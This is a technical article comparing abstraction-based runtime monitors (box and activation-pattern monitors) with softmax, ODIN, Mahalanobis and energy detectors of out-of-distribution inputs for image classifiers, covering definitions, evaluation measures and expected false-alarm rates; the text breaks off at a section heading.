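# How abstraction monitors compare with softmax, Mahalanobis and energy-based detectors of novel inputs

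## The detectors, the kinds of novelty and the measures

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. In use, it also receives inputs of kinds that none of those examples showed. For instance, a traffic-sign classifier may receive a sign that is not on its list, or a classifier of handwritten digits may receive a letter. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD) or, more plainly, *novel*. Inputs of the kinds found in the training data are called in-distribution, or *familiar*.

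Researchers in machine learning and in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving things about programs, have both built checks that run beside a classifier and try to detect novel inputs. The usual check in machine learning is a score, a number computed from the network's outputs or inner neuron values that tends to be higher for novel inputs than for familiar ones. Formal methods researchers instead adapted abstraction, a technique from program analysis that replaces a complicated set of values with a simple set that encloses it. An *abstraction monitor* encloses the neuron values seen in training in such a set and rejects any input whose values fall outside it. Several groups have since tested the two kinds of detector against each other on image and driving data. Their results are hard to compare without exact definitions, because papers often use the same name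 for different detectors or different measured quantities.

### Why a classifier has no "none of these"

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the raw outputs or *logits*. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}},$$

and the classifier returns the class with the largest $p_i$. There is always such a class. The probabilities divide a total of one among the known classes and set nothing aside for anything else. Only the differences between raw outputs matter, so if an input lowers all of them by the same amount, the probabilities do not move. Ordinary training does nothing to change this, since it rests on what Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-world assumption: every test input belongs to one of the training classes.

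Training a network on examples of novel inputs, labelled as an extra class, is intractable according to Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, because the possible novel inputs are endless.

Softmax probabilities often don't spread out evenly when an input fits no class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to a raw output into large changes in probability. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), repeats the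 test with 10,000 pictures of shirts, shoes and bags from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

A *runtime monitor* is a separate check on each decision while the system is operating. For most machinery this check is simple, because a sensor measures the state and a rule decides whether the state is allowed. Perception is harder to check because nobody supplies the correct label while the car is driving. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists the available substitutes: a redundant sensor, domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, consistency between video frames, and inspection of the network's own decision process. All the detectors below use the last of these. In *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), the monitor and network run in parallel on the same input, and the combined system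 returns either the network's class or the warning "do not know". The surrounding system determines the response to a warning, such as braking or handing over to a human. A monitor never corrects a classification, and a false alarm can discard a correct one.

### Abstraction monitors

The *box monitor* of Henzinger and colleagues relies on the assumption that, in layers close to the output, inputs of the same class produce similar neuron values and inputs of different classes produce different ones. The user picks one of these layers, called the *watched layer*. If it has $d$ neurons, each input produces a vector $v$ of $d$ values. Building the monitor takes three steps.

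1. Run the training data through the finished network and collect, class by class, the vectors of those inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Split each class's vectors into clusters. The authors use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keep raising the number of clusters until the fit improves by less than a threshold $\tau$.
3. For each cluster $C$, take the lowest and the highest value of every neuron. These bounds define a box:

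$$B_C = \{\, v \in \mathbb{R}^d : \min_{w \in C} w_i \le v_i \le \max_{w \in C} w_i \ \text{ for every neuron } i \,\}.$$

At run time, the monitor accepts an input if $v$ lies in at least one box of the class that the network predicts. If even one neuron's value is outside a box's range for that neuron, $v$ is outside that box.

The paper's toy example has two neurons. Four training inputs of one class give the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so that class's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The second class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If a new input produces (0.02, 0.35), the monitor accepts it when the network predicts the second class. When the network predicts the first class, the monitor rejects the input because the vector is outside that class's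 box, even though it is inside the other one.

Users can loosen the monitor by enlarging every box, or tighten it by checking several layers and accepting an input only if it passes at every layer. "Box monitor" can also refer to a coarser version, presented in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, that uses one box for the whole training set and adds a margin $\delta$ at both ends of every range. This box contains all the per-class boxes built from the same data, so it accepts every input they accept and more.

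The monitor uses little memory, storing $2d$ numbers per box regardless of the size of the training set. For 84 neurons, 43 classes and three boxes per class, that is 21,672 numbers. It runs in well under a millisecond per image on a laptop. However, it needs a lot of training data. Boxes only grow as examples arrive, and with few examples they stay too small and reject familiar inputs. For the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, which has 43 classes and fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters ($\tau = 0.3$ instead of 0.07) and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

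An *activation-pattern monitor* keeps much less of each value. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, watch a layer of ReLU neurons, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones by zero. Each neuron contributes one bit:

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For each class $c$ the monitor stores the set $Z_c$ of all bit patterns that correctly classified training inputs produced. The Hamming distance $H(b, b')$ between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. When the network predicts class $c$, the monitor accepts an input with pattern $b$ if

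$$\min_{b' \in Z_c} H(b, b') \le \gamma,$$

where the user sets $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$ only exact matches pass. With three neurons, the single stored pattern 001 and $\gamma = 1$, the patterns 001, 101, 011 and 000 pass. The allowance grows fast in larger layers: with 40 neurons and $\gamma = 2$, one stored pattern covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns, though that is still a speck among the $2^{40}$ possible ones.

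The patterns are difficult to store. The original design uses binary decision diagrams, graphs that encode large sets of bit strings compactly and can be checked for a given pattern in time proportional to the number of neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 neurons, but Henzinger and colleagues ran out of 8 GB of memory on a layer of 84. For larger layers, the monitor can be restricted to the neurons that most influence the class, as measured by the gradient $|\partial f_c / \partial v_i|$. On GTSRB, it covered a quarter of the 84 neurons and only the stop sign class. More recent implementations store the patterns as plain arrays instead and compare them in parallel on a graphics processor.

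Cheng and colleagues choose $\gamma$ using labelled validation images of familiar classes, raising it until a rejection often coincides with a misclassification. On the stop-sign monitor, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 cut the share of rejected validation images from 32.92% to 4.58%. So neither abstraction monitor, as its inventors describe it, requires novel images at any stage.

### Statistical detectors

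Each statistical detector computes a number for every input and becomes a monitor once somebody sets a threshold. *Softmax confidence*, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the oldest and simplest. It takes the largest class probability, $\max_i p_i$, and rejects the input if that falls below a threshold $\alpha$. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the detector can work even with 91% confidence on noise, as long as familiar inputs score higher still, which they mostly do. The method has nothing to fit or store apart from $\alpha$. Henzinger and colleagues observe that it also fits the box framework, as a monitor that watches the output layer and gives each class a box that runs from $\alpha$ to 1 for that class's probability and is unbounded in every other direction.

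*ODIN*, by Liang and colleagues, modifies softmax confidence in two ways. It divides the raw outputs by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, and it shifts every pixel of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the resulting confidence:

$$S(x; T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big).$$

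The detector then runs the network again on the shifted image $\tilde{x}$ and rejects the input if $S(\tilde{x}; T)$ is at or below the threshold. The shift helps because it tends to raise the network's confidence more on familiar images than on novel ones. It requires a gradient computation and a second pass through the network for every input.

The temperature can change which of two inputs counts as the more novel. Take the raw outputs (6, 4, −4) and (6, 3, 3). At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.881 and 0.909, so the first input looks more novel, because its runner-up class is closer to the winner. At $T = 1000$, the value that Liang and colleagues use in their leading example, the scores are 0.3347 and 0.3340, and the order has flipped. For large $T$ the score is roughly

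$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar{f}}{K\,T},$$

with $\bar{f}$ the mean raw output. What counts now is the winner's lead over the average, and no longer its lead over the runner-up. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), this return from probabilities towards raw outputs is the key to ODIN's effectiveness.

Choosing ODIN's $T$ and $\varepsilon$ requires much more data than plain confidence does. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each novel dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on them, and kept the best pair. They did not reuse those images in the test, but the test images came from the same source, so ODIN was already tuned to the kind of novelty it was tested on.

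The *Mahalanobis score* measures distance in place of confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute from the training data the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. In the report's terms the features are again the values $v$ at a watched layer, and the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the covariance:

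$$D(x) = \min_c \, (v - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu_c).$$

The scaling accounts for neurons that move together. Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their scores are 1.05 and 20, because a high first value with a low second one is rare in training. Checking each neuron separately would treat the two points alike. The formula's justification assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by showing that a classifier built on the distance is about as accurate as the softmax. However, the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists arbitrary Gaussian assumptions among the habits that a rigorous design should drop.

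The Mahalanobis detector stores one mean per class and a $d \times d$ matrix, which for 512 features and ten classes is about 267,000 numbers. The full method of Lee and colleagues also shifts the input, much as ODIN does but towards the nearest class mean, and takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset as novel inputs, the plain score caught 54.5% of the novel images while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. The full method caught 96.4% and ODIN caught 86.6%, so whether Mahalanobis beats ODIN on this pair of datasets depends on which version is implemented.

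All of these figures come from tuning on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 novel images. When Lee and colleagues tuned on artificially attacked images instead, with no SVHN images, the full Mahalanobis method fell to 75.8% and ODIN to 40.3%. Tuning without any novel images evidently makes ODIN worse, although Liang and colleagues had reported that it hardly matters which novel dataset the tuning images come from.

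The *energy score* of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, needs only the raw outputs:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

usually with $T = 1$, so that nothing remains to tune but the threshold, which familiar data alone can fix. Higher energy means more novel. Liu and colleagues put a threshold on $-E$, to make familiar inputs score higher, while *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps the sign as above.

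Energy retains what the softmax discards, the overall level of the raw outputs. Consider the outputs (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10). In both cases the winner leads by two, and the softmax confidence is $e^2/(e^2 + 2) = 0.787$. The energies are $-\log(e^2 + 2) = -2.24$ and −12.24. No threshold on confidence can separate these inputs (nor can temperature scaling, which also depends only on differences), whereas an energy threshold anywhere between the two values does. The exact relation is

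$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + f_{\max}(x).$$

The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the energy and the highest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two differences offset each other. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a familiar CIFAR-10 photograph and a novel SVHN house number have nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

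The energy score depends on the overall level of a network's raw outputs, but the usual training loss does not directly fix that level. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all raw outputs changes the energy and leaves the loss unchanged. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that the loss pushes down the energy of the training data. If trained networks nevertheless give familiar inputs larger raw outputs, that is an empirical regularity, and it may hold for one network and fail for another. Liu and colleagues also offer a second method under the same name, which retrains the network on a large collection of unrelated images to force a gap in energy. This method belongs in a different category from the score alone because it requires outlier data and changes the classifier.

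| Detector | Fitted on | Stored | To be chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box monitor | Correctly classified training inputs | $2d$ numbers per box | Watched layers, $\tau$, enlargement |
| Activation-pattern monitor | Correctly classified training inputs | Set of bit patterns per class | Watched layer and neurons, $\gamma$ |
| Softmax confidence | Nothing | Threshold | Threshold |
| ODIN | Nothing | $T$, $\varepsilon$, threshold | All three, originally with novel images |
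| Mahalanobis score, full method | Labelled training inputs | Class means and a covariance matrix per layer | $\varepsilon$, layer weights, threshold, originally with novel images |
| Energy score | Nothing | Threshold | Threshold |

### What counts as novel

The most common test uses unknown classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes two ways to construct one. Experimenters can train on one dataset, such as digits, and test with another whose labels do not overlap, such as clothing. Or they can train on some classes of a single dataset and hold back the rest until testing, as Henzinger and colleagues do when they train on the first $k$ classes and test on all of them. Held-out classes make the test harder because they lack the differences in lighting, background and resolution that often separate two datasets. A detector can succeed on those differences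 without detecting the new class.

The usual terms for this contrast are *near* and *far* novelty. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Near novelty means other small photographs of objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and far novelty means digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. The curators had to delete 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. For ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 diverse classes, they could not separate near from far by content, so they sorted the novel datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. A finding that detectors do worse on near novelty is therefore partly true by definition for ImageNet.

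*Changed conditions* such as fog, rotation or lower contrast are more contentious because the object still belongs to a known class. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still a dog and remains in-distribution, and that a good system should accept and classify it. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, list such shifts among five threats a monitor should flag, with new classes, noise, anomalies and adversarial inputs. Rejecting a foggy image of a known class therefore counts as a false alarm in the first benchmark and a success in the second.

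Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should detect novelty or prevent wrong outputs. These aims coincide when an input belongs to an unknown class, because any answer the network gives is wrong, but they can conflict when the novelty is fog, because the network may well be right. Ferreira and colleagues score both. When their monitor rejects a familiar image that the network misclassified, they record a false positive for novelty detection and a true positive for preventing failure.

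*Sensor noise* degrades an image but leaves it recognisable. An *anomaly*, as Ferreira and colleagues use the word, is an image whose content has been destroyed, such as a black frame or an image with many displaced pixels, so no class would be correct.

*Adversarial changes* are tiny alterations computed to make the network err. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's loss. ODIN uses the same kind of shift for the opposite purpose. Lee and colleagues test detection of FGSM and three more elaborate attacks: BIM (which repeats the FGSM step), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The altered image looks unchanged to a person, so it is novel only to the network.

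### The measures

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 images, of which 100 are novel, with these results:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Familiar | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The *detection rate* is the share of novel inputs that the monitor rejects, 60/100 = 60%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs that it rejects, 45/900 = 5%. Together they form the monitor's *operating point*. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never rejects anything would be right on 900 of the 1,000 images, almost as many as the 915 this monitor gets right.

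Loosening the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so comparing two monitors at different false-alarm rates may not show which is better. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random familiar one. If four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two novel ones score 3.5 and 5, the novel input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Chance gives 50%. AUROC requires a graded score, so a plain box monitor, which only accepts or rejects inputs, must first be given one.

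*FPR95* is the share of novel inputs that a monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The monitor in the table accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so its FPR95 is 40%. Lee and colleagues report the complement, here 60%, as "TNR at TPR 95%". AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently because FPR95 measures performance at one threshold and AUROC covers the whole range. In the tests of Liu and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the novel data, replacing softmax confidence with energy improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but worsened AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%.

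The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) condenses the four cells of the table into one number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no better than chance. With TP for rejected novel inputs, FN for accepted novel inputs, FP for rejected familiar inputs and TN for accepted familiar inputs,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The table gives an MCC of $(60 \cdot 855 - 45 \cdot 40)/\sqrt{105 \cdot 100 \cdot 900 \cdot 895} = 0.54$. Unlike the other measures, MCC depends on how common novelty is in the test, so values from test sets with different proportions of novel images are not comparable. If the rates stay at 60% and 5% and the test still has 900 familiar images, MCC drops to 0.25 with only 10 novel images and rises to 0.59 with 900.

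The largest source of confusion is that papers define "positive" in opposite ways. Liang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues call familiar inputs positive, so for them a false positive is a novel input that the detector accepts. Zhang and colleagues and Ferreira and colleagues call novel inputs positive, so a false positive is a false alarm on a familiar input. The monitor in the table has a false positive rate of 40% under the first convention and 5% under the second. The meaning of FPR95 also changes. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the novel inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. This share can't be determined from the table. AUROC and MCC are the same under either convention.

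Henzinger and colleagues instead count every rejection as a positive, and as a true positive if the rejected prediction was wrong, even when the image belongs to a familiar class. If the network had misclassified 15 of the 45 rejected familiar images in the table, they would count 75 true positives and 30 false positives. Their charts show percentages of the whole test set, so these counts would appear as bars of 7.5% and 3%, even though the monitor's detection rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 5%.

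## What the definitions alone predict

The definitions of box monitors and statistical detectors are enough to work out which novel inputs each detector is bound to miss. With a little probability theory, we can also calculate how many false alarms to expect from a box monitor.

### What a box monitor guarantees

In Proposition 1, Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor always accepts an input that was used to build it. The input's vector helped set the bounds of its cluster's box, so it cannot be outside them. The proposition doesn't cover training inputs that the network misclassifies, because they are not used to build the boxes.

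Proposition 1 does not determine how well a monitor detects novel inputs. A monitor that accepts every input satisfies it but detects nothing. A monitor with a separate zero-width box around each training vector also satisfies it, but rejects almost every input outside the training set, whether novel or familiar.

A novel input's vector can land inside a box. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running another detector in parallel. But if the network maps a novel image and a familiar image to the same vector, no detector that reads only that layer can tell them apart. More generally, perfect detection is impossible when the familiar and novel distributions overlap, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that even when the distributions do not overlap,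 no method can learn to detect novelty in all cases, under technical conditions that include a limit on the complexity of the available detectors. The positive results in the 2025 paper require further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs. A guarantee about detection therefore needs an assumption about where novel inputs lie, which Proposition 1 does not include.

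Proposition 2 is about false alarms from a *converged* monitor, one whose boxes would not grow with any further input of a known class. Such a monitor rejects a prediction only if the input does not belong to the predicted class. This is close to a restatement of the definition, since a correctly classified input outside its class's boxes would have made them grow. A rejected input need not be novel, because it may belong to another known class that the network confused with the predicted one.

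Finite data does not guarantee convergence. If a neuron's values vary continuously, the next familiar input always has some chance of exceeding the highest value so far. For image classifiers, a converged box exists in principle, because pixel values are bounded and so are the neuron values computed from them. But it may be much larger than the box around the training data, and a larger box accepts more novel inputs. In some of their tests, Henzinger and colleagues simulate convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes. Proposition 1 is enough to guarantee that this removes the false alarms on those images.

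### Softmax confidence as a box

The softmax rule is a box monitor on the output layer. Each class $c$ has a box whose only limits are $\alpha \le p_c \le 1$, and the monitor checks only the box of the predicted class. That class has the largest probability, so the test $p_c \ge \alpha$ is the same as the softmax rule, $\max_i p_i \ge \alpha$.

A softmax confidence threshold is a special case of a box, but it is not fitted the way Henzinger and colleagues fit theirs. The user chooses the threshold $\alpha$, whereas a fitted box would start at the lowest winning probability among the class's training inputs. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the softmax monitor rejects a training image that the network classified correctly with probability 0.8, so Proposition 1 does not hold for it.

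The same trick works for any score with a threshold. For example, adding a neuron that computes the energy score turns the energy detector into an interval on that neuron. So the reduction is no reason to expect boxes on hidden layers to catch whatever softmax confidence catches. Henzinger and colleagues tried combining the two, found no superior combination, and suggest this may be because one is a special case of the other. This explanation is weak if the boxes come from hidden layers, because those boxes do not include the softmax box.

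### What boxes miss and what distances miss

The earlier pair of neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9 also shows what a box misses. Suppose the box runs from −3 to 3 on each. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both well inside the box. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{x^2 - 1.8\,xy + y^2}{0.19} = \begin{cases} 4.2 & \text{for } (2, 2) \\ 80 & \text{for } (2, -2). \end{cases}$$

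If the values are Gaussian, about 12% of familiar inputs have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as that of (2, 2), but fewer than one in $10^{17}$ have one as large as that of (2, −2). An ellipse that touches all four sides of the box contains 98.9% of the familiar inputs and fills only 34% of the box. Few familiar inputs fall in the rest of the box, but the monitor accepts any input there. Cheng and colleagues draw the same situation to explain why Mahalanobis distance can succeed where checks on single neurons fail.

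Clustering helps somewhat. If k-means splits the training vectors into an upper and a lower half along the diagonal, the upper box runs from roughly −0.5 to 3 on both neurons and the lower one from −3 to 0.5, so (2, −2) is outside both. But (2.8, −0.4) is still inside the upper box, even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is 53. Henzinger and colleagues also try "octagons", which add limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. The difference $v_1 - v_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 here and equals 4 at (2, −2), so an octagon would easily reject that point. However, the storage and checking time for octagons grow with the square of the number of neurons.

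The Mahalanobis score can miss novel inputs when a class's features are not Gaussian. Suppose one neuron is near −3 for half of a class's training images and near +3 for the other half, with a spread of 0.1 around each. The mean is 0 and the variance is about 9. A new input with the value 0 gets a score of 0, the most familiar score possible, although no training image has a value near 0. The training images themselves score about 1. A single box from −3.3 to 3.3 also accepts the new input, but two boxes, one per cluster, reject it.

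The shared covariance matrix can also make the Mahalanobis detector miss novel inputs. In an example with two equally common classes whose means are far apart, one neuron has variance 0.1 in class A and 1.9 in class B, so the shared variance is 1. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs requires a threshold of about 5.1 on the squared distance, and practically all false alarms are in class B. A novel input at a distance of 2 from the mean of class A scores 4 and passes, although it is more than six of class A's own standard deviations away. A box built from a few hundred images of class A would reach only about 1 on either side of the mean, so it would reject this input.

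Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, find both problems in networks trained on ImageNet. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 87.1% accuracy, features have heavier tails than a Gaussian and the variances differ between classes. On NINCO, a set of novel images for ImageNet classifiers, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with a less accurate network (84.5%) whose features fit the assumptions better. On SwinV2-B, the score rises with the length of the feature vector, so it misses novel images with short vectors. Müller and Hein use this to explain why the score often misses simple images such as a plain black square. To correct this, they scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance.

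A box monitor might miss those images. On a ReLU layer, many of the lower bounds are zero, so a vector near zero is in range unless the predicted class has neurons that were active for all of its training images.

### How many false alarms to expect

Consider one neuron and a box built from $n$ training inputs. A new familiar input makes $n + 1$ values. If they all come from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the new value is the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the smallest with the same probability. It is therefore outside the range with probability $2/(n+1)$, whatever the distribution. The box accepts the input only if all $d$ neurons are in range. If the neurons are independent, the false-alarm rate, averaged over possible training sets, is

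$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{d}.$$

The table shows this calculation for three cases, along with the limits that apply if the neurons are not independent. The cases correspond roughly to a class of MNIST digits with 40 watched neurons, a sparse traffic-sign class with 84, and an ImageNet class with the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

| Training inputs $n$ | Neurons $d$ | Independent neurons | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
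|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 40 | 1.3% | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 84 | 28.5% | 0.4% | 33.5% |
| 1,300 | 2,048 | 95.7% | 0.2% | no useful limit |

If neurons are independent, a plain box needs about 39 training inputs per class for each neuron to keep false alarms at 5%. For 2,048 features, that is about 80,000 images of every class, so the box would be useless if the neurons were even close to independent.

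Correlation usually lowers the false-alarm rate, because neurons that move together tend to leave their ranges together. If all neurons rise and fall together, the rate is that of a single neuron, $2/(n+1)$. The rate is always at most $2d/(n+1)$, the sum of the single-neuron rates. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) derives the product rule for two independent coordinates with upper limits only. It also bounds how far the rate for one training set can stray when few training points determine the accepted region. At most $2d$ points determine a box, one for each side. With 6,000 inputs and 40 neurons, the bound implies that at least 95% of training sets give a box with a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%, however the neurons are correlated.

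If a ReLU neuron was zero for at least one training input, no later value can be lower, so only the upper limit can cause a false alarm. If this holds for every neuron, the 28.5% in the table drops to about 15% or less. A neuron that was zero for all of a class's training inputs has a box of zero width. It rarely causes false alarms and can be a good detector, since any novel input that activates it fails the check.

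*Clustering* can only raise the false-alarm and detection rates, because the clusters' boxes all lie inside the single box for the class. If 6,000 inputs form three well-separated clusters of 2,000, each box has a third of the data, and the false-alarm rate for 40 independent neurons rises from 1.3% to 3.9%.

*Enlargement* lowers both rates by amounts that depend on the tails of the distribution, which did not matter in the original formula. With 500 inputs and 84 independent neurons, widening every interval by 10% lowers the false-alarm rate from 28.5% to practically zero if the neuron values are uniform, and to roughly 13% if they are Gaussian. If the tails are heavy, with the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinking like $1/x^3$, the rate stays a little above 20%.

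Another weakness of the formula probably makes its estimates too low. It treats new familiar images as interchangeable with the images used to build the box, but training has already adjusted the network to the latter. On CIFAR-10, the networks of Henzinger and colleagues were 99% accurate on training images and between 71% and 95% accurate on test images, depending on the number of classes. Neuron values may well spread more widely for new images than for training images. The method allows the boxes to be built from familiar images that the network did not train on, which would remove this problem but reduce $n$.

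### Turning a box into a score

A test of a plain box monitor yields only one operating point, and enlarging the boxes gives another. To cover all sizes at once, let a box $B$ have centre $m_i$ and half-width $r_i$ on neuron $i$. The smallest factor by which the boxes of the predicted class must grow before one of them contains $v$ is

$$s(v) = \min_{B} \; \max_i \frac{|v_i - m_i|}{r_i}.$$

The original monitor accepts an input if $s(v) \le 1$. A score of 1.27 means that the boxes would have to be 27% wider to accept the input. Rejecting every input with a score above $t$ gives the same decisions as scaling all the boxes by $t$, so the score is enough to reproduce the monitor at any box size. Values of $t$ below 1 shrink the boxes and reject more inputs. Henzinger and colleagues compute this score for their rejected inputs and propose using it to choose the enlargement that gives a desired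 false-alarm rate.

The same construction works for sets other than boxes. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas, 2019) takes any family of sets in which each set contains the smaller ones, and defines a point's score as the size of the smallest set that contains it. The paper is about prediction intervals, but the definition also applies to monitors. For an activation-pattern monitor, the score is the Hamming distance to the nearest stored pattern. This distance is always a whole number, so the monitor has few possible operating points.

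How the boxes are enlarged affects which inputs look most novel. The toy box from the previous section runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on one neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the other. The vector (0.58, 0.48) is 0.06 outside the box and scores 1.55. The vector (0.41, 0.55) is only 0.04 outside but scores 2.33, because the box is narrower in that direction. If the boxes grew by a fixed margin $\delta$ instead of a percentage, as in the monitor that Cheng and colleagues describe, the first vector would look more novel. The choice matters most for neurons that never varied in training. The box has zero width along those neurons, so only a fixed margin can extend it to include new values.

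If accept and reject are the only two scores and ties count as half, a plain box monitor would have an AUROC of (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate)/2. A monitor with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would get 77.5%, which may be far below what the same boxes achieve at other sizes. Monitizer, a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors, leaves the box monitor out of its AUROC table. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) scores an input by how many neurons are out of range or by how far out they are, instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

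### Comparing at equal false-alarm rates

The fairest comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed and asks which detector catches more novel inputs.

1. Set aside familiar images that played no part in training the network, fitting the detectors or testing them.
2. Score these images with each detector, and choose each threshold so that every detector rejects the same share of them, say 5%.
3. Measure the detection rates on the same novel images, and check the false-alarm rates on fresh familiar ones.

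Gupta and colleagues restate a standard guarantee for step 2. With 999 set-aside images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. On average, new familiar inputs then exceed it at most 5% of the time, and at least 4.9% of the time if there are no ties. The guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and applies equally to enlarged boxes, Mahalanobis distance and energy. The false-alarm rate still varies from one threshold to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 images and 2.2 points for 99, according to the exact law that Calafiore gives for such thresholds.

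If only a plain box monitor is available, an evaluator can instead measure its false-alarm rate on familiar images and set the thresholds of the statistical detectors to match. The box then needs no score, but the comparison applies only at that false-alarm rate.

Comparing detection rates at different false-alarm rates can be misleading. Suppose a box monitor rejects 68% of novel inputs and 29% of familiar ones, while softmax confidence at some threshold rejects 60% and 5%. If the softmax detector also rejected a random quarter of the inputs it now accepts, its rates would be 70% and about 29%. The box monitor therefore does worse than softmax confidence combined with random rejection. Measuring the gap requires equal false-alarm rates, which can be reached by lowering the box monitor's rate or adjusting the softmax threshold.

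## Box monitors against softmax confidence in their authors' own tests

Henzinger and colleagues tested the box monitor against softmax confidence in the paper that introduced the monitor. The same three authors ran a second comparison in 2021, when they proposed a graded version. By then other groups were treating plain boxes as the baseline to outperform.

### Training on the first k classes

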